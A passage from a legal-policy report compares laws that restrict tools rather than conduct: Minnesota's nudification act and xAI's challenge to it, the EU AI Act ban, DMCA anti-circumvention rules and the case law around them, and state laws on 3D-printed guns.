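xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026, five days before the act took effect. The complaint called it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", in words quoted in Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*.

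The trial judge, Donovan Frank, ruled against xAI three times, each time without deciding whether the act is constitutional. On July 31 he refused a temporary restraining order. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he wrote that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the governor signed the act suggested that the harm was not immediate. On September 4 he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the lawsuit. He again cited the delay and held that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to the case summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A few days later he declined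 to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026).

The Eighth Circuit then granted xAI the pause that Frank had refused. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that the one-sentence order of October 2 gave no reasons. Appeals judges usually consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so they probably thought xAI's case had some merit. But they may simply have disagreed with Frank about the delay.

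The pause may apply only to xAI, though headlines suggested it was broader. In its original motion, xAI asked the court to bar enforcement "against xAI". If the Eighth Circuit granted only that, the act still applies to every other company, including those that sell dedicated undressing apps.

The constitutional dispute is about overbreadth, a First Amendment doctrine that lets a court strike down a law if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state can point to many legitimate applications, because the Constitution does not protect child sexual abuse images or obscenity. xAI also concedes that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent. The two sides disagree about the act's other applications.

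xAI's best example involves men without shirts. President Trump had posted an AI-generated picture of himself, the vice president, some cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. xAI argues that the act would ban making it, as News From The States reported. The argument sounds strained until one looks up the definition. The act borrows its meaning of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault statute, where the term includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast of any human being. That list makes sense for unwanted touching. Applied to pictures, it can take in a bare-chested senator.

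The state's lawyers replied that the law protects people's control over how they present themselves, so it properly covers a picture altered to show a fully clothed man in only swimming trunks. They also argued that a satirist can still make the same picture in Photoshop, which takes skill, and that parody falls outside the act anyway because no reasonable viewer takes it for fact. The parody argument works only for fakes that look fake. A convincing picture of a shirtless politician, made as a joke with an automatic tool, still seems to meet the definition, and the lawyers more or less accepted that in their first argument.

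The act also has no exception for an adult who wants to use such a tool on her own picture. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered that she can take a nude photograph instead. It compared her to a teacher in a hypothetical that plaintiffs raised in a copyright case, who breaks the lock on a DVD to show a clip in class. The court in that case answered that the teacher could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button. The office and the court both assumed that people lose little when the law closes off one means of expression and leaves others open. That assumption is more persuasive for a DVD clip than for, say, a medical illustration that a patient wants to see on her own body.

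xAI's objection to liability without fault bears most directly on general tools. The company says the law would hold platforms liable even after good-faith, state-of-the-art efforts at prevention, according to Mealey's' *X.AI Sues, Seeks To Block Minnesota ‘Nudification’ Law* (2026). In reply, the state used xAI's own figures against it. In 2026 alone the company had suspended some 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation, so it could clearly identify misuse. It had also admitted that it could switch off the editing feature selectively. These facts are awkward for xAI, but they don't answer the objection for a company whose filters nearly always work.

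Finally, xAI argued that the state needed nothing more because narrower laws already existed, including Minnesota's own 2023 act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The state replied that it needed the broader law because the narrower ones had not stopped the abuse, and that going after distribution alone was like setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of fixing the leak.

Minnesota also argued that its act regulates "conduct", a word that can confuse readers using the five levels. First Amendment law contrasts conduct with speech, and the state meant that the act governs what a product can do rather than what anyone says with it. This report calls that a tool rule. The state's lawyers cited earlier cases about other tools, including decisions upholding the ban on software that breaks copyright locks and a 2026 ruling that computer code for printing guns was not expressive. One of those decisions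 compared selling lock-breaking software to selling lock picks for burgling a bookstore. If the Eighth Circuit accepts the comparison, precedents about DVDs will have helped to uphold a rule about image models. That would be slippage from one field of law to another, which would not be visible in a study of Minnesota's deepfake statutes alone.

The act affected a general-purpose product while it was in force. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users for fear of fines (MPR News, 2026). eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* predicted that one nationwide service would offer different capabilities in different states. The suspended features presumably had lawful users too, and nobody seems to have counted the lawful edits Minnesotans lost or the fake nudes the suspension prevented.

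### Grok and the European ban

In late December 2025, Grok gained an image-editing feature on Musk's social network X that let users alter a picture someone else had posted and publish the result with one click. RAINN gave Minnesota's legislators an estimate that about 65 percent of the pictures made in the first 11 days were photorealistic and sexualized. That would be 3 million pictures, or about 190 a minute, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers more than fake nudes, since "sexualized" is a broader term, and much of the outcry concerned women whom users had put into bikinis or underwear.

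In January, xAI said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing and would apply further limits wherever local law prohibited the results, according to the Free Speech Center. The scandal made it much harder to treat nudification as a problem of obscure apps, because a well-known company had supplied the feature inside a general product on one of the world's largest social networks.

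The British government announced the child abuse offense in February 2025 and a ban on nudification tools in mid-December, just before the Grok scandal. The scandal did speed things up, and ministers brought the 2025 offense of creating fake intimate pictures into force in February 2026, about eight months after Parliament passed it.

In the EU the scandal seems to have mattered more. In 2024 the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, dealt with deepfakes mostly by requiring labels. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify and delay parts of the EU's digital rules. The proposal contained no ban on nudification, but legislators added one during negotiations in 2026. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices that the EU prohibits outright, and it applies from December 2, 2026.

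The ban covers AI systems intended for making child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of real people without their consent. It also covers systems that a company puts on the market "without reasonable safety measures" against such use, which brings in general image tools whatever their purpose. Under a ban based only on purpose, the maker of a general image model with no filters could truthfully say that the model is for advertisements and cartoons. Nearly any good image model can produce a fake nude unless its maker prevents it, because the model's usefulness depends on the same abilities to draw bodies and keep a face recognizable. Whether the supplier has broken the law then depends on what it did to address the risk, such as refusing certain requests, checking uploads for real people or scanning the output.

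For general tools, the ban operates at level 4, although its place in a list of prohibitions suggests level 5. Companies may sell the technology if they add safeguards. The hardest cases will probably be models that anyone can download, since users can remove the filters afterward and it is unclear what a reasonable measure would be.

The three tool rules treat an imperfect filter differently. Suppose users try a million times to nudify pictures with a general image model, and its filters stop 99.9 percent of the attempts, letting a thousand fakes through. If each fake counts as one unlawful use in Minnesota, the maximum penalty is $500 million, however careful the company was. In Britain, the company has a defense if it can prove that it took all reasonable steps. In the EU, it has not broken the ban if its measures were reasonable. Minnesota's act is the strictest of the three toward general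 tools, though it covers the smallest market.

### Old laws or new software?

| Place | Law | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2015 offense of disclosing private sexual pictures | 1 | Replaced by the 2023 act |
| Britain | Online Safety Act 2023: sharing fakes, duties on platforms | 2 | In force |
| Britain | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: creating or requesting fakes | 1 | In force |
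| Britain | 2026 duty to remove images within 48 hours | 2 | In force since June 29, 2026 |
| Britain | 2026 offense on generators of fake intimate pictures | 3, arguably 4 | In force since June 29, 2026 |
| Britain | 2026 offense on generators of child abuse images | 3 | Not in force in late August 2026 |
| Tennessee | ELVIS Act (2024) | 3 | In force |
| US federal | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | 2 | In force; platform duties since May 2026 |
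| Minnesota | 2023 law on sharing deepfakes | 1 | In force |
| Minnesota | 2026 nudification act | 4 | Paused on October 2, 2026, during xAI's appeal |
| EU | 2024 directive on sharing fakes | 1 | National laws due by June 2027 |
| EU | 2026 ban in Article 5 of the AI Act | 4 | Applies from December 2, 2026 |

The dates suggest a common cause. If rules on conduct led to rules on tools over time, Britain should have had a tool rule well before the others, and the EU should not have had one yet. Instead the three tool rules arrived almost together. The EU's ban on tools even applies six months before the directive's deadline for member states to punish the people who use them. Some members already had such laws, but the directive was too new for anyone to argue that it had failed. All three places faced the same software. In a handout to the Minnesota legislature, RAINN reported 200 million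 visits to 16 nudification websites in the first half of 2024. Grok came too late to have started the British or Minnesotan efforts but in time to help them.

Minnesota offers the best evidence that a narrow law contributed, because supporters of the new bill said explicitly that the existing law had left a gap. But without the 2023 act, Kelley would have been no better off, and her case for a new law would have been at least as strong. The act may have mattered because it removed another way to respond. Without it, legislators who wanted to respond to the 80 women could have passed a law against sharing deepfakes and felt that they had done something. By 2025, Minnesota already had that law. Legislators could still have taken the milder step of making it an offense to create the pictures, but the victims and their sponsors asked for a ban on the tools.

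Britain first passed a milder law, which made it an offense to create sexual deepfakes. In December 2025, before that offense came into force, the government promised to ban nudification tools as well. Police had not yet been able to use the offense, so nobody could have known whether it would work.

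## Did copyright law move from copying to the tools for copying?

Before restricting tools, the United States relied on rules against copying for far longer than Britain relied on its deepfake offenses. Congress passed the first federal copyright act in 1790, and for two centuries owners enforced their rights mainly by suing people who copied without permission, whether with a printing press, a photocopier or a tape deck. Congress restricted copying machines in 1992 and 1998, after home equipment and then the internet had made copying cheap.

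### The video recorder

Courts have long held people liable for knowingly helping someone else infringe copyright, as well as for infringing it themselves. In 1976, Universal City Studios and Disney tried to apply that principle to a manufacturer by suing Sony over the Betamax, a machine that people used to tape television programs at home. The studios argued that Sony was liable for the taping.

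The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* in 1984. Justice Stevens borrowed a test from patent law and held that a company that sells copying equipment is not liable for its customers' infringement if the product is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. Sony's Betamax video recorder met this test for two reasons. Some owners of programs were happy for viewers to record them and watch later, and the studios had no right to prevent that. Stevens also held that recording a program to watch later at home was fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, even if the owner objected.

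This test protects general tools well because it depends on what a product can do, not on what most buyers do with it. The studios had asked the Court to extend a rule about conduct to the tools themselves, without new legislation, and the Court refused by a vote of 5–4. Stevens left it to Congress to take "a fresh look" at the technology.

Courts have changed the law only a little since then, and the bigger changes came from Congress. In 2005 the Supreme Court held file-sharing companies liable because they had promoted their software for piracy. In March 2026 it sided with Cox, an internet provider that record companies had sued over its customers' infringement. Cox had not encouraged the infringement and its service had substantial lawful uses, according to a case summary in internetcases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward*.

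### The 1992 bargain

Digital audio tape alarmed record companies because a copy of a copy sounded as good as the original, so one purchased album could supply a whole school. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital audio recorders to contain the Serial Copy Management System. A recorder with this system will copy an original disc, but it adds a code to the copy that prevents such recorders from copying it again.

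The act therefore reached level 4 (safeguards required of general tools) without an earlier, separate law on dedicated tools. It also banned devices meant mainly to defeat the system and imposed a levy of 2 percent on recorders and 3 percent on blank media to benefit the music industry. In return, Congress barred infringement suits over noncommercial home taping. The same statute thus introduced the tool rule and loosened the conduct rule, the kind of exchange Volokh recommended.

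The 1992 mandate did not spread to other machines. Its definition of a recorder left out general-purpose computers. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, an appeals court ruled in 1999 that the act did not cover the device. Music was moving onto computers by then, so the mandate soon applied to very few of the devices people used.

### How Congress came to ban the tools

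In 1995 a Clinton administration task force under Bruce Lehman, the head of the patent office, proposed a ban on devices for getting around digital locks. Bills based on the proposal stalled in Congress. Lehman then took the idea to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, where delegates adopted two treaties in December 1996. The treaties require countries to provide "adequate legal protection" against bypassing the locks. The delegates had dropped a draft article that would have banned devices, so the treaties do not mention them.

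Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. According to Judge Pillard (2024) in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, it did so because it foresaw that films, music and books would soon be available online, and because it was obliged to carry out the WIPO treaties. American officials had helped create that obligation, and a ban on the act of bypassing digital locks would arguably have met it, but Congress chose to ban the tools as well.

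*The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, by the law firm Stoel Rives, attributes the DMCA mainly to the spread of computers and the internet, and partly to better cryptography, which made locks worth protecting. These developments would have put pressure on Congress whatever it had done about tape recorders in 1992. But the 1992 act did make the DMCA easier to draft. It described the forbidden devices as ones that "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate" the copying system, and the DMCA's definition of circumvention uses the same four verbs in the same order.

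### Section 1201, clause by clause

The anti-circumvention rules are in section 1201 of the copyright statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* sets out in full. They distinguish two kinds of lock. An access control keeps people from opening a work without authority, as encryption does on a film. A copy control limits what they can do with the work once they open it.

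| Kind of lock | Breaking the lock | Making or supplying a tool to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Banned by 1201(a)(1), with exemptions | Banned by 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | Not banned, though the copying may infringe | Banned by 1201(b) |

The ban on breaking access controls was new. Pillard quotes a Senate report that acknowledged "the conduct of circumvention was never before made unlawful" and compared it to breaking into a house. The ban covers conduct, but it applies even if the person never goes on to infringe copyright. Congress delayed it for two years while the bans on tools took effect, so between 1998 and 2000 people could legally use a lock-breaking program but not sell one.

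Both bans on tools use the same test. A company may not make, import, offer or supply a product that meets any one of three conditions: its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, it has only limited commercially significant use other than circumvention, or the seller knowingly markets it for circumvention.

The second part of the test sounds like the Sony rule but works very differently. Suppose 10,000 people buy a program for copying encrypted DVDs, and 9,000 of them use it only to make short clips that count as fair use. Under the Sony rule the seller is safe, because 90 percent of the use is lawful. Under section 1201 the seller has broken the law, because all 10,000 buyers are circumventing the encryption, whatever they do with the film afterward, and the program has no other use.

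For most products, section 1201 is at level 3, a rule on dedicated tools. Under 1201(c)(3), a clause that manufacturers obtained, the section does not require a consumer electronics, telecommunications or computing product to respond to any particular lock. A computer maker can ignore a film studio's copy control as long as the computer isn't itself a forbidden tool.

Analog video recorders were an exception. Section 1201(k) required manufacturers, within 18 months, to make new VHS recorders respond to a copy control that spoils a recording by disturbing the machine's automatic adjustment of the signal. This is a level 4 rule, but a narrow one. It exempted professional and secondhand machines, and it barred using the control to stop people from taping ordinary free broadcasts, which preserved the practice the Supreme Court had protected in 1984. Recorders in Sony's Betamax format, which had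 nearly disappeared by then, did not have to comply until Americans bought 1,000 of them in a year.

### Permission to pick a lock that nobody may sell

Some people have good reasons to break an access control. During the drafting, critics warned that copyright owners could restrict access to everything and charge for each use. Congress responded with an exemption process that a House report called a "fail-safe". Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, exempts groups of users whom the ban would otherwise prevent from using certain works lawfully. The 2021 exemptions covered, among others, teachers and filmmakers using short clips, scholars running text analysis on collections of electronic books, and owners repairing devices ranging from alarm clocks to MRI machines.

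These exemptions cover the act of breaking a lock but not the tool used to break it. Under clause 1201(a)(1)(E), no one can use them as a defense to any other claim, including a claim for supplying tools. A teacher may therefore copy a scene from an encrypted disc for class, but a shop may not sell her a program to do it. The permanent exemption for libraries lets a library break a lock while it decides whether to buy a work, but expressly bars it from making a tool that breaks one. Congress was more generous to engineers, allowing people to develop some of the tools they need under the exemptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together.

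The mismatch arises because an exemption can depend on who is breaking the lock and why, but a program that breaks it works for anyone, and its seller rarely knows whether the buyer is a teacher or a pirate. If shops could supply exempt users, nearly everyone could get the program. Restricting the tools hurts lawful users who can't write their own software, including most teachers.

A 2024 exemption from the Librarian of Congress allowed owners and repairers to break the digital locks on commercial food equipment. The repair company iFixit had requested it because of the soft-serve ice cream machines at McDonald's, which are known for being out of order. iFixit pointed out that it still could not distribute a tool for breaking the locks.

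In the same round, researchers asked for permission to bypass protections on generative AI models to test them for bias and other harmful behavior. The Librarian refused on the Register's advice. The Register accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies suspending their accounts or enforcing restrictive terms of service. Section 1201 does not govern either practice, so an exemption from it would not have helped.

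Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor, had meanwhile asked the courts to strike down section 1201(a). Green wanted to look for security flaws in locked devices. Huang wanted to sell a machine that would let people edit protected video streams, for example to show a presidential debate beside a live commentary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented them, argued that people should not have to petition an official every few years before exercising their right to fair use.

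Green got a broader exemption for security research in 2018, which removed his main complaint about the ban on breaking locks. Huang got no exemption, and one would not have let him sell his device anyway. The appeals court held in 2022 that he was unlikely to win, since the device would defeat nearly every protection on streaming video. In 2024, the same court rejected Green and Huang's overbreadth challenge to the law as a whole. Pillard reasoned that breaking a lock or selling the means to do so usually expresses nothing, and noted that some fair users may be better off with an exemption than with fair use. A filmmaker with an exemption knows beforehand that she may break the lock, while one who relies on fair use has to guess how a judge will rule. This advantage is limited to users whom the Librarian has exempted, so it does not help Huang.

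### DVDs, printer cartridges and garage doors

The first important test of the ban on tools involved DeCSS, a free program that Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and others released in 1999. Film studios encrypt DVDs and supply the keys only to licensed makers of players, but DeCSS decrypts a disc without a licensed player. Eight studios sued several people who had posted the program, including Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*.

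In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to keep DeCSS off his website and to stop knowingly linking to other sites that offered it. The defendants said people needed the program to play their own discs on computers running Linux and to make fair use of films. Kaplan answered that the Sony test still applied to claims of infringement but was no defense to a claim under the new law. An appeals court upheld his order in 2001. The ban on linking brought the law on dedicated tools back to level 2, because it restricted someone for telling readers where to find one.

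Other DVD cases reached the same result. Judge Saylor reviewed them in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026), a ruling in a dispute over AI-generated music. In one, VidAngel, a company that streamed films with the offensive parts removed, argued that the encryption was not an access control because anyone could open a disc with a licensed player. The appeals court disagreed in 2017, saying that permission to open a disc in one way does not extend to other ways of opening it.

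Manufacturers also used section 1201 to sue over products that had little to do with piracy. Lexmark made printers that checked for a signal from the toner cartridge, so only its own cartridges would work. Static Control sold a chip that imitated the signal. Lexmark claimed that the chip gave access to the copyrighted software inside the printer. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2004, reasoning that the check did not control access to the software because anyone who owned the printer could read it straight from the printer's memory.

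Chamberlain, a maker of garage door openers, sued Skylink over a universal remote control that worked with Chamberlain's system. The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, ruled for Skylink the same year on broader grounds. It required a reasonable connection between the circumvention and a use that copyright owners can legally forbid, and found none because people who open their own garage doors don't infringe anyone's copyright.

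These two decisions limit the statute, but unevenly. A manufacturer can satisfy the Lexmark reasoning by designing a lock that does block access to the software. The Chamberlain reasoning would still stop that manufacturer from using copyright to keep out rival parts, but the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes Silicon Valley, rejected it in 2010. As Pillard noted, no other federal appeals court had adopted it by 2024. Meanwhile, cars, insulin pumps and household appliances have come to contain locked software, and section 1201 covers those locks too. The law covers much more than it did in 1998, at the same level and with the same wording, because more products now fit its description.

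### The mandates that failed

Under clause 1201(c)(3), a studio could put a copy control on a film but could not make computer companies build machines that enforced it. Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, tried to change this in March 2002 with the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, which covered practically any hardware or software that could copy or display copyrighted works in digital form. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a security standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have imposed one, and selling a device without it would have been illegal.

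Disney and the film industry's trade association supported the bill. Intel, Microsoft and other technology companies fought it, as did the consumer electronics makers, EFF and many programmers, who realized that it would cover free software. Senator Patrick Leahy, whose Judiciary Committee was responsible for copyright law, also opposed it. The bill never came to a vote in committee.

The film industry had more success at first with a smaller proposal, the broadcast flag. Broadcasters would attach a marker to a digital television signal, and receivers would have to limit copying of any program that carried it. The FCC adopted this rule in November 2003 for receivers made from July 2005. The American Library Association, other library groups, EFF, Public Knowledge and consumer organizations challenged the rule, and the appeals court in Washington struck it down in May 2005. The judges held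 that the FCC could regulate broadcasting, but that Congress had never given it power over what a receiver does with a program after the broadcast is complete.

Congress could still have passed a broadcast flag law after that ruling. Supporters introduced bills to authorize the rule, but none became law, and the FCC removed the rule from its regulations in 2011.

An opponent of the DMCA would have predicted the Hollings bill in 1998, and the DMCA did help prompt it by leaving a gap that the bill responded to. This follows the enforcement-need route, except that the broader law never passed. Congress had accepted mandates for digital audio recorders in 1992 and video recorders in 1998, when each covered one kind of machine and the manufacturers had negotiated the terms. The Hollings bill would have covered every computer company at once, and several of them were richer than the studios. Smaller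 steps might have worked better, but the broadcast flag was a small step and also failed. More than two decades later, American copyright law still does not require computers in general to enforce digital locks.

### Locks on the open web

Since 2025 copyright owners and websites have used section 1201 against AI companies that collect training data, and against the businesses that help them. A circumvention claim has an advantage over an ordinary infringement claim because fair use is not a defense to circumvention. An AI company could persuade a court that training on songs is fair use and still lose over how it obtained them. The statute sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a company had downloaded a million recordings and a court counted each as one act, the damages would be between $200 million and $2.5 billion.

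The music generator Suno told record companies in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with the free programs YT-DL and YT-DLP. YouTube hides the address of each media file behind a "rolling cipher", an encryption method that changes periodically. The record companies say Suno broke an access control. Suno replies that the cipher prevents only copying, since anyone can listen on YouTube for free, and that the law does not forbid bypassing a copy control. *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use* (Kim, 2026) reports that Nvidia made the same argument against a group of YouTube creators and added that Congress left this gap on purpose to allow fair use.

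In August 2026 Saylor allowed the claim against Suno to go ahead. He wrote that, by Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a player with every disc. But he decided only that the claim was plausible, and left open how the cipher and the download programs work. *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain* (Whitford, 2026) reports that a New York court reached a similar result in April in Sony Music's case against Udio, another music generator. In January a California magistrate judge accepted the theory outside AI, against someone accused of copying clips for YouTube reaction videos, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026).

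A second group of cases concerns websites that try to keep bots out. SerpApi sends Google automated searches that look like human ones and sells the results to customers, including the AI search company Perplexity. Google tries to block these searches with SearchGuard, which sets puzzles for suspected bots. Google and the discussion site Reddit, whose posts appear in Google's results, sued SerpApi for getting past SearchGuard.

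Google has lost twice so far in its scraping suit against SerpApi. The statute protects a lock only if the lock operates with the copyright owner's authority, and other people own most of what appears in search results. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Google had not plausibly shown that it had those owners' authority, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. She dismissed the main claim on July 20, 2026 and the rest on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint.

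Reddit did better in New York over the same lock, SearchGuard. It could point to an agreement that required Google to protect Reddit's content, according to Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The court let Reddit pursue SerpApi for supplying a forbidden tool and Perplexity for using it. SerpApi had objected that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages anyone can read. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door with face recognition that opens for residents and stays shut for other visitors.

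The comparison fits SearchGuard well, but anyone can view Reddit's pages, whereas most houses are closed to the public. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology blog, objected that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts. The court held that the law lets "any person injured" sue, and that Reddit owns tens of thousands of posts itself. Writing for EFF, Stoltz (2026) warned in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that such suits also threaten researchers and journalists, who need automated tools to study what people post online.

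Courts have refused to treat all unwanted access to a website as breaking a digital lock. In December 2025, a New York judge dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask automated visitors to stay away but that does not block them (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*).

These suits concern how companies gather data, and none would restrict an AI model as such. The old law has again come to cover more conduct without becoming a control on the technology itself. The makers of download programs face more legal risk. Yout, whose service saves YouTube streams as files, asked the courts to declare the service lawful, and an appeals court heard the case in February 2024, according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*. If the rolling cipher turns out to be only a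 copy control, Suno's downloads were not circumvention under the 1998 act. But section 1201(b) also bans tools for breaking copy controls, so the same ruling could clear the AI company that used the program and leave the program's supplier liable.

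## Did gun laws move from printed weapons to design files and printers?

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that would require 3D printers to block the printing of guns, whereas Congress never required ordinary computers to enforce copyright locks. 3D printers build objects layer by layer from digital files, and people use them to make toys, spare parts and prosthetic limbs, so these laws apply to a general-purpose tool. Neither law restricts sales yet, and possibly neither ever will.

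A gun is itself a means of doing harm, so in one sense every gun law is a tool rule. This section therefore starts from the illegal gun to see whether the law has moved toward printing technology. A ban on making, selling or owning such a gun is at level 1, laws on design files are at level 2, laws on kits and unfinished parts are at level 3, and duties on printers are at level 4.

### From the gun to the file

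The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 bans guns that a metal detector would miss or whose main parts would not show up properly on an airport X-ray. Congress passed it after manufacturers began selling pistols with plastic frames, which people feared hijackers could carry onto planes. The act applies no matter how the gun is made. In December 2013, seven months after a Texas company published files for printing a mostly plastic pistol, Congress renewed the act for ten years. Some senators wanted a stricter version, but Congress kept the old text, and it renewed the act again in 2024. The federal law on the weapon has therefore stayed at level 1 for 38 years, even after printable guns appeared.

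Federal officials used a different law against the files. In May 2013, the Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted the files for its single-shot pistol, the Liberator. Days later, the State Department told the company to take them down, citing export rules for military equipment. Under those rules, posting technical data where foreigners can read it may count as exporting it without a license. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online elsewhere. Export licensing normally belongs at level 5, but this demand is at level 2 because the department used licensing to stop the spread of instructions and did not restrict printers.

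Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that its files were speech. Courts had accepted that argument for encryption software in the 1990s. An appeals court voted two to one not to block the government's demand, without deciding the speech question. The government settled in June 2018, agreeing to let the company publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs.

Several states objected, and on July 31 a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. The dispute ended in 2021, after the government moved regulation of most gun exports to the Commerce Department. The department still requires a license to post ready-to-print gun files where people abroad can get them.

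Without waiting for the Seattle case, New Jersey's attorney general wrote to the company in July 2018 and threatened to sue under the state's ordinary public nuisance and negligence laws, according to Judge Cheryl Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The company took the files off its website but mailed them to customers on USB drives that autumn. In November the legislature made it a crime for an unlicensed person to print a gun or gun part (level 1). It also criminalized giving files for printing one to an unlicensed person in the state, online or by any other means (level 2).

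New Jersey reached level 2 within five months of the federal settlement. The timing suggests that legislators were reacting to the federal government's decision to give up a control more than they were building on an earlier narrow law of their own. This differs from the routes described by Volokh and by Rizzo and Whitman, in which one restriction leads to the next.

### Are gun files speech?

Defense Distributed also challenged the New Jersey law, and lost in February 2026 at the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use." The company offered files ranging from ones a printer can run directly to plain text about how to assemble a gun. Its complaint did not contain enough facts for the judges to decide which files, if any, were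 expressive. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add those facts.

The court therefore left open the possibility that gun files can be speech. In the xAI case, Minnesota's lawyers cited the ruling as support for regulating software, but it is weaker support than a ruling on the merits would have been. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group that sued alongside the company, complained in *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. In *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), Bloomberg Law saw some good news for technology companies, since the judges had accepted that sufficiently expressive code could be protected.

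The test matters well beyond guns because a legislature can ban a purely functional file without satisfying the First Amendment, which removes the main constitutional obstacle to a level 2 rule. But much code is both functional and expressive. An engineer may read a design file to learn from it, and a printer can run the same file without anyone reading it.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more." New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response anyway, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).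 This suggests that at least one justice took the petition seriously. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and the Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case. The petitioners also asked the Court to decide whether a New Jersey court should have sent the lawsuit back to Texas, a procedural dispute that has taken up much of the past eight years. The justices could take up that question without deciding whether the First Amendment covers code.

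### Kits

Before cheap printers, most people who built guns at home started from a kit of nearly finished parts. Sellers treated these parts as ordinary merchandise, so buyers got them without a background check and built "ghost guns", which have no serial number for the police to trace. In 2022 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule requiring gun-building kits to carry serial numbers and their sellers to follow the same rules as for finished guns.

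With no new statute, the ATF relied on the Gun Control Act of 1968. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court agreed, seven to two, that the act could cover kits. Barros Farrar recounts in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the Court reasoned that the word "weapon" can describe unfinished objects "when their intended function is clear."

This moved the law from level 1 to level 3 by stretching a definition, the route Rizzo and Whitman focused on. The Court's reasoning also limits how far the definition can stretch. A box of pistol parts has an obvious purpose, while a printer and a spool of plastic could be used to make almost anything. An agency could hardly call them an unfinished weapon, so a rule on printers needed a new law.

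The kit rule may still have made such a law more attractive. Kit sellers are a chokepoint because they are few and the ATF can inspect them. But someone who prints the parts at home does not need a kit seller, so the only businesses left to regulate are those that supply the files, the plastic or the printer.

### What the states passed in 2026

By June 2026, eleven states generally prohibited 3D-printed guns and six more required them to carry serial numbers, according to the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, cited by Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, an Associated Press report. Most of the year's new laws stayed near the gun. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* describes five of them besides New York's:

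- Maine banned the sale of guns without serial numbers and required the numbers on all privately made guns.
- Virginia banned making, selling or possessing guns without serial numbers, and included unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that hold a gun together.
- Colorado banned the use of 3D printers and similar machines to make guns, unfinished parts, large magazines and devices that speed up firing.
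- Washington passed a similar ban, covering computer-controlled milling machines as well, and added restrictions on the design files.
- New Jersey, which already punished people for distributing the files, banned unlicensed people from possessing them.

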